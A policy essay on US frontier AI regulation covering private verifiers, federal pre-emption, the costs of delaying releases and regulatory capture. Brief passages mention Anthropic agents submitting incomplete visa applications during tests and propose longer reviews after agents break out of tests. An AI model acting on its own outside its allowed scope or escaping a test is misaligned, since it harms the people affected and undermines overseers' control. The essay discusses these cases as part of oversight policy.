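Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the idea in a 2023 paper on "regulatory markets". The government would set an outcome, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private regulators that could show they achieved it. Every developer in the market would have to hire one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that no longer achieved the outcome.

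Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version in 2025. A developer certified by a licensed private body would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. If the body were negligent, the government could revoke its licence and its clients would lose their protection, so developers would have a reason to avoid a lax certifier. However, some victims could no longer sue. Since liability is already weakest for the largest harms, the body's standards would have to prevent more harm than the threat of lawsuits did.

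The FRONTIER Act is closer to Hadfield and Clark's proposal. It makes outside assessment compulsory, and Trahan's summary lists no protection from lawsuits in return. The June draft would have required an assessor for every large developer, while the July bill requires one only for very large ones. Trahan's office argued in June that private verifiers are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". They can probably change a test faster than an agency can change a rule. They may subcontract specialised parts of an assessment but remain responsible for the whole, which is sensible because few organisations can test for both biological and cyber risks.

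But somebody has to check the verifiers, especially because developers choose and pay them. FCC staff, for example, uncovered the Dongguan laboratory's copied reports. An understaffed AI office might see that a verifier's report arrived on time but have nobody who could tell whether the tests were any good. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, report to Congress every year on the verification market and its independence from the AI industry, but Congress might take years to act.

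Hadfield and Clark's plan therefore reduces the government's need for expertise less than it first seems to. The government can leave daily testing to others, but it still needs people who can repeat a test and recognise a bad one.

### Federal rules as a floor or a ceiling

A weak federal office would matter less if states could make up for it with their own laws. Pre-emption, the displacement of state law by federal law, can set either a ceiling, which stops states from requiring more than federal law does, or a floor, which is a minimum that states may exceed.

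The deadline for reporting a safety incident, for example, is 72 hours in the FRONTIER Act and normally 15 days in California. A federal floor would displace California's deadline because 15 days is weaker than 72 hours, but it would let another state require reports within 24 hours. A federal ceiling would block that 24-hour requirement.

As introduced, the bill mostly limited what states could require. Section 9 bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. It does not affect general laws, rules for companies that deploy AI, protections for minors, or states' own purchases. Trahan's summary says the clause is aimed at the existing California, New York and Illinois statutes, but a judge might read "new" as covering only laws that states pass later.

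Trahan's outline of 19 November changed the clause to "floor preemption", according to Broadband Breakfast. Floor preemption lets states keep stricter laws, but it isn't always obvious which law is stricter. If a state required reports within 24 hours but only for incidents that injured somebody, its law would set a shorter deadline than the federal one but cover fewer incidents. The final text needs to specify whether to compare the laws as a whole or duty by duty, and who decides.

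The best argument for a ceiling is that a developer offers the same model everywhere. If one large state required approval before release, a developer would have to follow that rule nationwide or shut out the state's residents. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), wants one standard for companies in all 50 states. The CCIA's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from an assumed increase in the use of AI. The estimate also concerns state AI laws in general, so it is of little help in judging a bill that covers a few frontier developers and leaves most other state rules in place.

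However, a ceiling depends entirely on the federal rules being good and arriving on time. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal frontier safety framework yet proposed but thought its sweeping pre-emption made it harmful on balance. The draft would have placed a three-year block on state laws about how companies develop models. The July bill narrowed the clause, and Nat Purser, who had worried about the draft, praised the change in a statement published by Capitol Releases.

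Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, opposes broad pre-emption and called three years "a lifetime in AI". Yet he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. His Utah bill, which he plans to reintroduce, would make AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents. The two positions would be consistent if he sees the state bill as a stopgap.

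For catastrophic risk, a national rule makes sense once a working office can enforce it. Until then a floor is safer, because a state can act if the office opens late or never opens. As another safeguard, the bill would let state attorneys general enforce the federal duties, though they could not write the missing federal rules.

Meanwhile, even without a pre-emption statute, the administration has pressured states over their AI laws. Executive Order 14365 set up a Justice Department task force to sue over state AI laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argued in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025) that an order alone cannot displace state law. He is right about the law, but states can give in to pressure before a court rules. Colorado replaced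 its 2024 AI Act with a weaker one in May 2026, while lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department were still pending.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump set up a task force on 4 October 2026 to coordinate federal policy on AI, which his administration now calls "super intelligence". Jay Clayton leads it while remaining director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) lists the other leading members as the FTC's chairman, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

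The Super Intelligence Force has to examine the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what role the federal government should play. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) adds that the force will review how companies report hacks and other incidents, and how the government could respond better under its existing powers. If the force goes no further than those powers, export controls will remain the government's strongest known tool against a dangerous model.

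Clayton has already acted somewhat like a regulator. Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. According to MeriTalk (2026), Clayton said officials told the company to help those affected repair their systems and to prevent a repeat. Anthropic had good reasons to comply, but the reports on the Force mention no power to fine a company that refused.

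The Force has 120 days to deliver its recommendations, so they are due by 1 February 2027 if the count began on the day of the announcement. By then Democrats will have controlled both chambers of Congress for about four weeks, and Trump will need their votes for any recommendation that requires a new law.

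## What advance control costs in innovation

Whichever regulator Congress chooses will sometimes delay a useful model. The telephone industry offers a way to measure what users lose, because American regulators delayed two services that later became very popular.

### Voicemail and mobile telephones

The MIT economist Jerry Hausman put a price on both delays. Hausman (1997), in *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications*, used sales data to estimate how demand for a service falls as its price rises. He then worked out the "virtual price" at which nobody would buy it, since a service that regulators keep off the market might as well cost that much. A customer who would have paid $12 and pays $8 gains $4. If demand falls in a straight line, the gains of all customers add up to:

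½ × (virtual price − actual price) × number of customers

For voicemail supplied by the telephone company, the actual price was about $8 a month and the virtual price about $13. With 16 million subscribers, that comes to:

½ × ($13 − $8) × 16 million × 12 months = $480 million a year

Hausman thought this was too low. His main estimate, $1.27 billion a year, used a curved demand line, which allows for a few customers who value the service very highly. In 1981 AT&T had asked to offer voicemail, but the FCC refused to let it combine the service with ordinary telephony, partly because it feared that telephone customers would pay some of the cost. The court that broke up AT&T then barred its former local companies from the business until 1988. They launched voicemail in 1990, five to seven years late by Hausman's count.

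The delay to mobile telephones cost far more. Hausman estimated that they were worth $24 billion to $50 billion a year to consumers and were delayed by seven to ten years. If the service had been well established in 1983, at prices 50% above those of 1994, consumers would have gained $33.5 billion that year in 1994 dollars, or $16.7 billion with half the demand. He estimated the total loss from the delay at close to $100 billion.

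These figures rely on guesses about prices that nobody observed. Ariel Pakes, an economist who commented on the paper, distrusted the statistical method for that reason but found the lower estimates convincing. Gregory Rosston, then the FCC's deputy chief economist, pointed out that a handset cost $2,600 in 1983 and $250 in 1991, so an earlier service might have been much more expensive than Hausman assumed. The FCC's mid-1970s plans would also have allowed only one mobile operator in each area, while its later decision allowed two. Hausman had testified for local telephone companies against the FCC's network-sharing prices, so he was not neutral. Still, even a quarter of his total would be a large loss, and the FCC spent much of the delay deciding which companies should get the frequencies, not checking whether the service was safe.

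Other studies also link lighter regulation to more new services. *Regulation, Innovation, and the Introduction of New Telecommunications Services* (Prieger, 2002) used a period of lighter FCC rules as a natural experiment and estimated that firms would have introduced 62% more services without the stricter rules. *Telecommunications Regulation and New Services* found that the rate of new services in Indiana tripled and approval delays almost disappeared after the state moved away from rate-of-return regulation. Neither result shows how valuable the extra services were.

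### The case for innovation without prior permission

Clinton's 1997 framework for electronic commerce was meant to avoid such delays on the internet. Where government had to act, it was supposed to keep the law predictable, minimal and simple. Congress followed in 1998 by banning new taxes on internet access for three years.

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, turned this approach into a general principle in his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation*. He argues that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that anyone who wants to restrict them should have to prove serious harm. On this view, a policy designed to prevent the worst outcomes will also prevent the best ones, and nobody can list in advance what a rule will stop. AT&T once forecast that the United States would have about 1 million mobile subscribers by 1999, but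 the country already had 42 million by the end of 1996. CEI makes a similar case for AI, calling for "institutional humility" and for letting technologies emerge without political approval.

The internet's success is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The United States also had rich investors, strong universities and a regulated telephone network that anyone could use. In 1996 Congress shielded websites from most liability for what their users posted, so the period does not show that lawsuits can replace advance rules. Thierer himself accepts precaution against harm that is highly probable, immediate, catastrophic and irreversible. An AI disaster could be catastrophic and irreversible, but nobody can show that it is highly probable. People who accept his principle could therefore still disagree about whether frontier models call for precaution.

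### Thirty days out of seven weeks

Time is expensive in frontier AI because a leading model soon has a better rival. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led its index of AI capabilities for about a year after March 2023, and no model since has led for even four months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. A 30-day review would take up:

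30 ÷ 49 ≈ 61% of that time

Suppose a model earns its developer an extra $10 million a day while it leads, and a rival will overtake it 49 days after its planned release. If only this developer has to wait 30 days, it leads for 19 days and loses $300 million. If its rivals have to wait as well, the rival's model also arrives 30 days late and the developer still leads for 49 days. It gets its $490 million a month later, which costs it about $4 million at 10% interest.

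Delaying a release also costs users money, separately from what the developer loses. Most of the money a developer loses when it gives up its lead goes to a rival, but nobody gains what users lose. Suppose each new leading model is worth $5 million a day more to its users than the one before. A 30-day wait then costs them $150 million per release, or about $1.1 billion a year with a release every seven weeks. This loss does not shrink when all developers wait, because users then have no new model to switch to.

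Both sums hold only if the delays do not accumulate. Developers use their latest models to help write the next ones, so a rule that also stopped internal use could slow research. If each model had to clear a review before work on the next could start, ten 30-day reviews would delay the eleventh model by 300 days. A review required only before release would avoid most of this delay but leave internal use uncontrolled.

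A fixed deadline for the regulator's decision limits how much consumers lose from delay. On Hausman's figures for 1983, a 30-day wait for mobile telephones would have cost them less than $3 billion. They lost far more because the FCC could postpone its decision for years. The American government has already made one open-ended request for AI. In June 2026 it asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and have access approved customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026).

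### Compliance costs and small firms

There is little good evidence on what frontier safety rules cost. Hausman could measure the loss from delay only after customers had bought the delayed services, and most AI rules are too new for a similar estimate. Scott Wallsten, a telecommunications economist, argues in the Technology Policy Institute's *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* that the analytical foundations for AI governance do not yet exist. He proposes a small independent institute to build them, at about $12 million a year.

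The figures business groups cite are for other kinds of law. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce cites a projection that Colorado would lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output because of its 2024 AI Act. That law dealt with discrimination by AI systems and covered many ordinary businesses. Colorado replaced it before it took effect, so nobody can check the projection.

A rough calculation shows how the costs of the FRONTIER Act might fall. Suppose its safety framework, yearly audit and reports need 15 staff at $400,000 each and $2 million in fees, or $8 million a year:

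| Developer just above the threshold | Yearly AI spending | Cost of compliance as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Large | $333 million | 2.4% |
| Very large, before the cost of outside assessment | $3.3 billion | 0.24% |

The burden is ten times heavier for the smaller company, which puts it at a disadvantage but probably would not stop it from competing. Companies below both tiers would have much lighter duties. A start-up that builds on someone else's model would have no duties under the bill, though a delay at its supplier would still affect it.

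Unclear rules may harm small firms more than expensive rules do. The White House finished its framework for reviewing models by the start of August 2026 but kept it confidential, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In September, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that open-source developers had been largely left out of the preview. In mid-October, outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

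Large companies also face unclear penalties. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that Emil Michael, vice chair of the president's AI task force, said the administration would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". A developer cannot price that risk, and an investor may assume the worst. A published rule with a fixed deadline could cost companies less, even if it required more of them.

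### Competition with China

Trump said he called off the first signing of his June order because he did not want the government to slow innovation. CBS News attributes the administration's support for AI development to a belief that the United States must dominate the technology and stay ahead of China.

The size of the American lead over China limits how long the United States could delay releases without falling behind. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. If Chinese developers did not wait, a 30-day review would cut the average American lead in released models to about six months, and a year-long approval process would put the United States about five months behind. A long wait would also push some users towards open-weight models,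 which Epoch AI estimates are about four months behind the best closed ones.

However, these gaps are between released models. A developer waiting for clearance still has its new model, and the military could use it if the law allowed. Delay may even slow foreign companies that train their models on the outputs of American ones. Chinese developers must also wait for their own regulator before offering a public service, though for different reasons.

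Fear of falling behind China is a good argument against a long or unpredictable approval process, but a weak one against a month of testing. A lead improves safety only if the country uses some of it to give developers time to test a model before somebody else builds it.

### The $600 billion estimate

The largest number in the American debate is the $600 billion that CCIA expects pre-emption to save the federal government by 2035. CCIA lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) adds up two savings:

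| Saving | How CCIA calculates it | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper federal contracts | $1.3 trillion of professional services × 15% higher productivity × 20% more use of AI | $39 billion |
| Extra tax revenue | 17.3% of the extra output from AI, which reaches 1.5% of GDP by 2035 | $561 billion |

The 1.5% figure comes from *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), which compares an economy that uses generative AI with one that has none. CCIA counts the whole difference as the benefit of pre-emption, so its calculation assumes that AI would add nothing to American output over the next decade without pre-emption. But CCIA itself argues only that state laws would probably slow adoption significantly.

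Arnon also gives a very preliminary estimate that AI as a whole could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion between 2026 and 2035. CCIA's estimate for pre-emption alone is one and a half times that. If pre-emption accounted for a fifth of the extra tax revenue (also a guess, chosen to match the 20% that CCIA uses for contracts), that revenue would be about $112 billion and the total about $151 billion.

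Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) had put the saving at up to $269 billion. The main change between the two estimates was a rise in the assumed extra output over ten years, from $1.2 trillion to about $3.2 trillion. A single national standard may well save companies money, but these estimates are a poor guide to how much. Some opponents of regulation don't want a single standard. CEI, for example, prefers "competitive federalism", which leaves states room to try different rules.

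### Rules that help an industry grow

Until 1968, AT&T could stop its customers from attaching other companies' devices to their telephone lines. The FCC ended that in its *Carterfone* decision, and in the 1970s it began registering devices that met technical standards, so they could connect without AT&T's protective equipment. Registration was still advance control, but device makers now had to pass a published test instead of getting permission from AT&T, their competitor. Independent companies could then sell answering machines, fax machines and modems to anyone with a telephone.

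Rules that open markets to competitors can also discourage investment. Hausman made this objection to the network-sharing prices of 1996. Suppose a company spends $100 million on each of two new services, and one fails while the other earns $300 million, leaving a profit of $100 million. If the company had to sell the successful service to rivals at cost, it would recover only $100 million of the $200 million it spent, so it would have no reason to invest. Rosston replied that regulators could allow for risk when they set the price, or exempt new services for some years. An AI law that forced developers to share their models would need a similar allowance, whereas a safety test would leave developers free to set their own prices.

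Advance control may also protect an industry from its own accidents. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 killed nobody, but American regulators approved no new reactor for construction until 2012. Rising costs had already reduced orders, so the accident explains only part of the gap. Suppose an AI disaster would stop all releases for five years. A 30-day review would save the industry time on average only if it cut the chance of such a stop by more than:

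30 ÷ 1,826 ≈ 1.6 percentage points

Few releases are likely to be that dangerous, so the industry's own interest justifies only short tests of the riskiest models. The case for reviewing more models depends on the harm they could do to people outside the industry.

Approval can create demand when buyers cannot judge a product themselves. After Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described filthy meatpacking plants in 1906, meat sales fell, and the large packers came to support federal inspection partly to win customers back. Official checks might similarly increase demand for AI. CBS News polling found that nearly two-thirds of Americans thought government policy would probably not ensure that AI is used appropriately, but this does not show that they would use more AI after an official check. The current federal review is unlikely to persuade them, since neither the government nor the companies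 have to publish the results or say which companies took part. Users may wait longer for a product without learning how it did in the test.

### Removing old rules and tightening weak ones

A rule that suits the models of 2026 could be useless by 2029, and telecommunications law has several ways to remove outdated rules. Under the 1996 Act, the FCC must stop applying a rule to telephone companies if it no longer needs the rule to keep charges fair or protect consumers, and if dropping it serves the public interest. A company can petition for this, and the petition succeeds automatically if the FCC does not deny it within a year, or 15 months with an extension. In 2006, a Verizon petition about business broadband took effect without an FCC decision because the commissioners split 2–2.

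The same Act requires the FCC to review its telecommunications rules every two years and repeal those that competition has made unnecessary. This covers rules that no company has challenged, but an agency can easily treat a regular review as a formality. A sunset clause is harder to ignore because the rule ends on a set date unless somebody renews it. In 1992 Congress imposed a ten-year ban on exclusive deals for certain channels owned by cable companies. The FCC extended the ban twice, for five years each time, and let it expire in 2012.

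For frontier AI, the choice among these tools depends on what should happen if officials do nothing. A reporting requirement can safely lapse, and a sunset clause would make Congress consider whether anyone uses the reports. A duty to contain dangerous models should not lapse because a commission is deadlocked, as Verizon's obligations did, so a regular review with a published decision would be safer. The computing threshold goes out of date fastest and needs the most frequent review, perhaps every year.

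Thierer's burden of proof raises the same problem, because whoever has to prove something will usually lose when the evidence is thin. Nobody can prove that a new model is safe, and officials may be unable to prove that it is dangerous. The burden could depend on whether a release is reversible. For a hosted model, the developer would submit its evidence and wait 30 days, after which officials would have to justify any further delay. For an open-weight release, which is irreversible, the developer would have to show that the model met a published standard, and official silence would not count as approval. The open-weight rule would permanently block some harmless models, so it should apply only to models with specified dangerous abilities.

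Rules could also tighten automatically on a signal that the law sets in advance. For example, the normal review might last 30 days but rise to 90 if a model completed a defined attack on a simulated network without help, or if the developer's agents had broken out of a test in the past year. Developers would know the consequences of an escape beforehand, and officials would not have to improvise as they did in June. But a company could avoid the longer review by not looking for trouble, so outside testers would have to run the tests, and the penalty for hiding an escape would have to be worse than the extra 60 days.

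## The risk that companies capture the regulator

Rules that tighten automatically leave officials less to decide, but someone still has to choose the test and judge the result, and developers will try to influence both. Regulatory capture can occur without bribery if an agency depends on a company's engineers to explain the technology it regulates.

### Why a small group can beat a large one

Suppose a safety rule would cost five developers $100 million a year each and reduce every American's yearly risk of death by one in a million. At the usual $10 million per life, the rule is worth $10 a year to each person:

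Benefit to the public = 340 million × $10 = $3.4 billion a year

Cost to the developers = 5 × $100 million = $500 million a year

The rule's benefits are almost seven times its cost. But each developer could gain by spending tens of millions of dollars to stop it, while few people would give up an evening to read the bill for a benefit of $10.

In 1971 George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, built a theory of regulation on this imbalance. He argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation and that the rules work mainly for its benefit. Sam Peltzman, a colleague, added in 1976 that politicians also need votes, so they will favour an industry only until another favour would lose them more support from the public than it gained from the industry. The industry's gains therefore depend partly on how much the public notices.

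In a 1991 model by the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, a regulatory agency knows more than the legislature and can hide evidence about a company but cannot fake it. Suppose the agency discovers that a telephone company's costs are $40 million lower than the company claims. If the agency keeps quiet, the company keeps the $40 million and can afford to reward the agency's staff, for example with jobs later. The legislature can reward the agency for reporting such evidence, or change the rules so that the company gains less from silence. In the earlier example of a 30-day wait that applied to only one developer, hiding a bad test result could be worth $300 million to that developer. Hiding it would be worth even more if the delay were indefinite, which is another reason to keep reviews short.

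Officials who hope to work for a company may avoid offending it, and those who came from the industry may still think like their former colleagues. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, describe James Kwak's idea of "cultural capture", in which officials sincerely come to believe that helping the industry serves the public. Banning gifts to officials does not prevent this kind of capture.

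### When agreement is not capture

Officials may also agree with a company because it is right. To show capture, Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, ask for three things:

- an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could prove wrong
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
- deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

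Evidence that an industry benefited from a decision is not enough to prove that it captured the regulator. In 2011 Meredith Baker, an FCC commissioner, left for a job at Comcast four months after voting to approve its purchase of NBC Universal. Carpenter and Moss consider capture plausible in such a case but far from proven. They also distinguish weak capture, where regulation still does more good than harm, from strong capture, where the public would be better off abolishing or replacing it. If lobbying halved the benefit of the rule in the example to $1.7 billion, capture would be weak, because the rule would still be worth far more than it costs. Capture would be strong if the benefit fell to $400 million, which is less than the rule's cost.

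Some famous claims of regulatory capture have little evidence behind them. In 1927 the new radio commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasting, and later writers concluded that existing stations had arranged this to keep out competitors. Moss and Carpenter report that a closer study found essentially no evidence for this. Listeners and equipment makers had also supported the decision.

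New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls the definition of regulatory capture exceptionally demanding because people disagree about what the public interest is. Even the Civil Aeronautics Board, which kept new airlines off American routes until the 1970s, may not fully meet the definition. That standard of proof is reasonable for condemning an agency, but weaker evidence is enough for a legislator to take precautions, such as changing who pays an auditor.

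### AT&T and the devices it kept out

AT&T's ban on other companies' devices protected its own sales, since it owned Western Electric, which made its telephones. The company also had an engineering argument, that a badly made device might damage the network or injure a repairman.

That argument was hard to apply to the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that clipped over the mouthpiece so that other people in the room could not overhear a call. It had no electrical connection to the line. Its maker complained to the FCC in 1948, and seven years later the FCC sided with AT&T because the cup made speech less clear. In 1956 a federal appeals court reversed the decision, holding that customers could use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

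AT&T kept most of its ban on connecting other companies' devices to its telephone network. In 1959 Thomas Carter, a Texas businessman, began selling the Carterfone, a cradle that linked a telephone handset to a two-way radio by sound, so that a rancher out in the fields could take a call. AT&T threatened Carter's customers, he brought an antitrust suit, and the court referred the question to the FCC. In 1968 the FCC found that the device did no harm and struck down the ban.

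AT&T then required customers to rent a protective device from the telephone company before connecting other firms' equipment. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences concluded in 1970 that technical standards and certification could also protect the network. The panel gave the FCC engineering advice from outside AT&T before the FCC replaced the device requirement with equipment registration.

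AT&T also tried to keep competitors out of long-distance service. In 1963 a small company called MCI applied to build a microwave link between Chicago and St. Louis for business customers. AT&T objected that MCI would take the profitable routes and leave AT&T with the expensive ones. The FCC approved the link in 1969 by four votes to three, and service began in 1972. When MCI started selling ordinary long-distance calls, AT&T complained and the FCC ordered MCI to stop, but an appeals court overturned that order in 1977.

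AT&T clearly acted to protect its business, and the ban on the cup had no good public justification. But the FCC may have honestly believed that one company should be responsible for the whole network, and it worried that competition would raise local telephone bills. It seems to have sided with AT&T more because it shared the company's outlook and depended on its engineers than because AT&T had bought its support. The capture was also incomplete, since the FCC itself ended the ban on attachments and let MCI into the market.

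### Boeing's employees as inspectors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers approve parts of a design on its behalf. It has done this for decades because it could never hire enough engineers to check everything itself. Boeing's employees were doing much of this work on the 737 MAX before two of the aircraft crashed.

MCAS, the software behind the crashes, could push the aircraft's nose down based on a signal from a single sensor. During development, Boeing made MCAS more powerful and extended it to low speeds, but key FAA officials did not learn the full extent of these changes. The FAA eventually let Boeing approve the system's safety assessment, and agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2016 Boeing survey, which a House committee later published, 39% of the responding employees who acted for the FAA said they had experienced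 undue pressure.

The concealment does not prove capture, because a company can deceive a regulator that is trying to do its job. The House committee's 2020 report provides better evidence. It found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected, including on how to protect the MAX's rudder cables from engine debris. Congress had also expanded delegation in October 2018, weeks before the first crash, after industry lobbying. In 2020 it tightened the system by requiring the FAA to approve individual inspectors and penalising companies that interfered with them, but it kept delegation because the FAA still needed the manufacturers' engineers.

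An assessor of frontier models would likewise need to see later changes and have the power to reopen its judgment.

### Weak rules and closed markets

AT&T used regulation to keep competitors out, while Boeing benefited from weak checks. Moss and Carpenter call pressure to weaken regulation "corrosive capture" and think it is now probably much more common than attempts to block new competitors.

In AI, corrosive capture could mean exemptions for internal use, a computing threshold set just above what a company's next model needs for training, or a duty to follow a safety plan that the company can make as vague as it likes. Capture that shuts out rivals could mean a licence that only established companies can obtain, or a ban on open-weight models that are no more dangerous than hosted ones.

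A shortage of assessors could have the same effect. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* describes a hypothetical system in which only three firms qualify to inspect and every appointment takes nine months to get. Under the FRONTIER Act, such a shortage would at first affect only the largest developers, which have to hire an assessor. A growing rival would face the same wait once it became large enough to need one.

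Other industries might also want to control an AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) names lawyers, media companies and healthcare among the groups whose income AI could threaten. These groups could use safety rules to block useful AI products that compete with them.

A weak law can still shut out rivals. If it requires every developer to keep a large compliance staff but lets each set its own risk limits, the cost may drive a small company out of the market, while a large one can keep taking the same risks.

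### How AI companies influence policy

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, is the best early account of AI companies' influence. It dates from the start of 2024, when American regulation of frontier models barely existed, and draws on 17 interviews with policy experts, none of them then employed by a developer of general-purpose AI. Influence over which problems politicians discuss came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13 and influence over academics in ten. Most interviewees feared weak regulation or none, and only three discussed companies using rules against competitors. One interviewee said that regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run costs billions of dollars.

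Most of them did not think American AI policy had already been captured. Even so, Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% in 2023, and industry hired 85% of them. They also note that many companies supported regulation in public but much less so in private.

Researchers have since collected many more examples. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, found 249 instances of what it calls capture mechanisms in 100 news articles. Most involved shaping the public debate or evading existing laws. The paper calls the problem an emergency, but says that it does not measure the extent of capture. Breaking a privacy law and paying a fine does not show that a company has captured its regulator.

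Election spending now far exceeds spending on registered lobbying. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent roughly $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025. In the 2026 elections, Leading the Future, a network backed by the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent at least $54 million to support light federal regulation. Public First, backed in part by Anthropic, spent more than $63 million on candidates who want stricter rules. These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

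Leading the Future's clearest success was in a New York primary, where it spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the RAISE Act. He lost despite $15 million from Public First. Forty-one of the 48 candidates that Leading the Future backed won seats in Congress, but many were in safe seats. Ten of the 17 candidates that Public First backed won. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans backed by AI groups lost.

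The groups had already become more cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes them changing tactics after a backlash from both parties' voters. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports Sledge's finding that the two largest networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Money therefore did not buy the election, but a politician who saw what happened to Bores may still hesitate to write a similar law.

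People also move between government and the companies. Elizabeth Kelly, who ran the federal AI Safety Institute before it became CAISI, joined Anthropic in 2025. Michael Kratsios moved from the AI company Scale AI to a senior technology post in the White House. Both moves are understandable, since there are few experts on frontier AI and the companies employ most of them. If such moves become routine, officials may treat the companies as their next employers, though neither of these moves shows that an official did a company a favour.

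### A company that asks to be regulated

In 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who later became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that had created a railway commission. In a letter that Carpenter and Moss quote, he predicted that the commission would satisfy the public's demand for supervision while being "almost entirely nominal". Jamison recounts that in 1913, when the government was considering nationalising the telephone system, AT&T campaigned for private monopoly under regulation and compared its regulators to a board of directors that represented the public as well as the company.

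AI companies may have similar motives. They may prefer a mild federal law to strict state laws, or hope that Congress will require competitors to adopt practices the companies have already paid for. A company might also support a modest bill to reduce the chance of a ban.

However, a careful company would ask for regulation too. It might want to test its models for longer but stand to lose too much if it did so without a law. As in the earlier example, it loses far less from a 30-day wait if its rivals have to wait as well. The request alone does not show which motive a company has, and a company may have both.

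In September 2026 an OpenAI executive endorsed mandatory outside safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Yet Brockman was among the largest donors to the network that had helped defeat Bores. His donations were personal, and Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* relays a report that he backed out of giving another $25 million that month. A sceptic could say that OpenAI wants reviews by firms it chooses and pays, while a supporter could reply that mandatory reviews would still expose it to findings it could not control.

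Anthropic's position can also be read as either sincere or self-interested. The company has spent money to elect people who want stricter rules, and its draft bill would let the government block Anthropic's models. But the draft would also limit state laws and require a judge's consent, and both terms would help Anthropic. Stricter rules may also hurt competitors that have invested less in safety. Anthropic's sincerity would be easier to judge if Congress proposed a version without the terms that help the company and Anthropic still supported it.

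Industry support is not a reason to reject a rule. According to Saxena, Rep. Sam Liccardo said in September that disclosure and outside audits were attracting support from both large developers and safety advocates. Economists call such an alliance "Bootleggers and Baptists", after the two groups that gained from bans on Sunday alcohol sales. The allies may agree on a rule's general aim but want different details, so the details need the most scrutiny.

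### Whether higher stakes make capture worse

A regulator that deals with catastrophic risk has to keep some test results secret, so outsiders cannot criticise them. The regulator also has few independent experts to hire. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites research finding that most of the academic computer scientists studied had at some time received money from large technology companies or worked for them. A few very large developers can also coordinate more easily than hundreds of small ones.

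The rarity of disasters also makes a poor assessor harder to detect. An assessor that approves unsafe lifts will probably see an accident before long, but one that approves unsafe frontier models may look competent for ten years before a disaster occurs, and by then people will have come to trust it.

Keeping companies away from the regulator would not solve this. Semafor's *Debatable* presents the argument that rules written without developers' expertise would be ignorant and quickly out of date. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who seek this expertise turn to dominant companies with an interest in the outcome. Both concerns are sound, which is another reason for the agency to have its own testers.

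Higher stakes bring more public attention, which helps guard against capture. Two-thirds of voters in November's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, so a politician in Peltzman's model has more to lose by siding with the industry. The two largest funding networks also want opposite things, whereas in AT&T's era no company of similar wealth funded the other side. But voters are more likely to notice a new data centre than a change in how an assessor samples test results.

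Liability has limits, but fear of lawsuits or of the disaster itself may also lead some executives and employees to oppose weak checks. A law can help them by protecting those who report problems.

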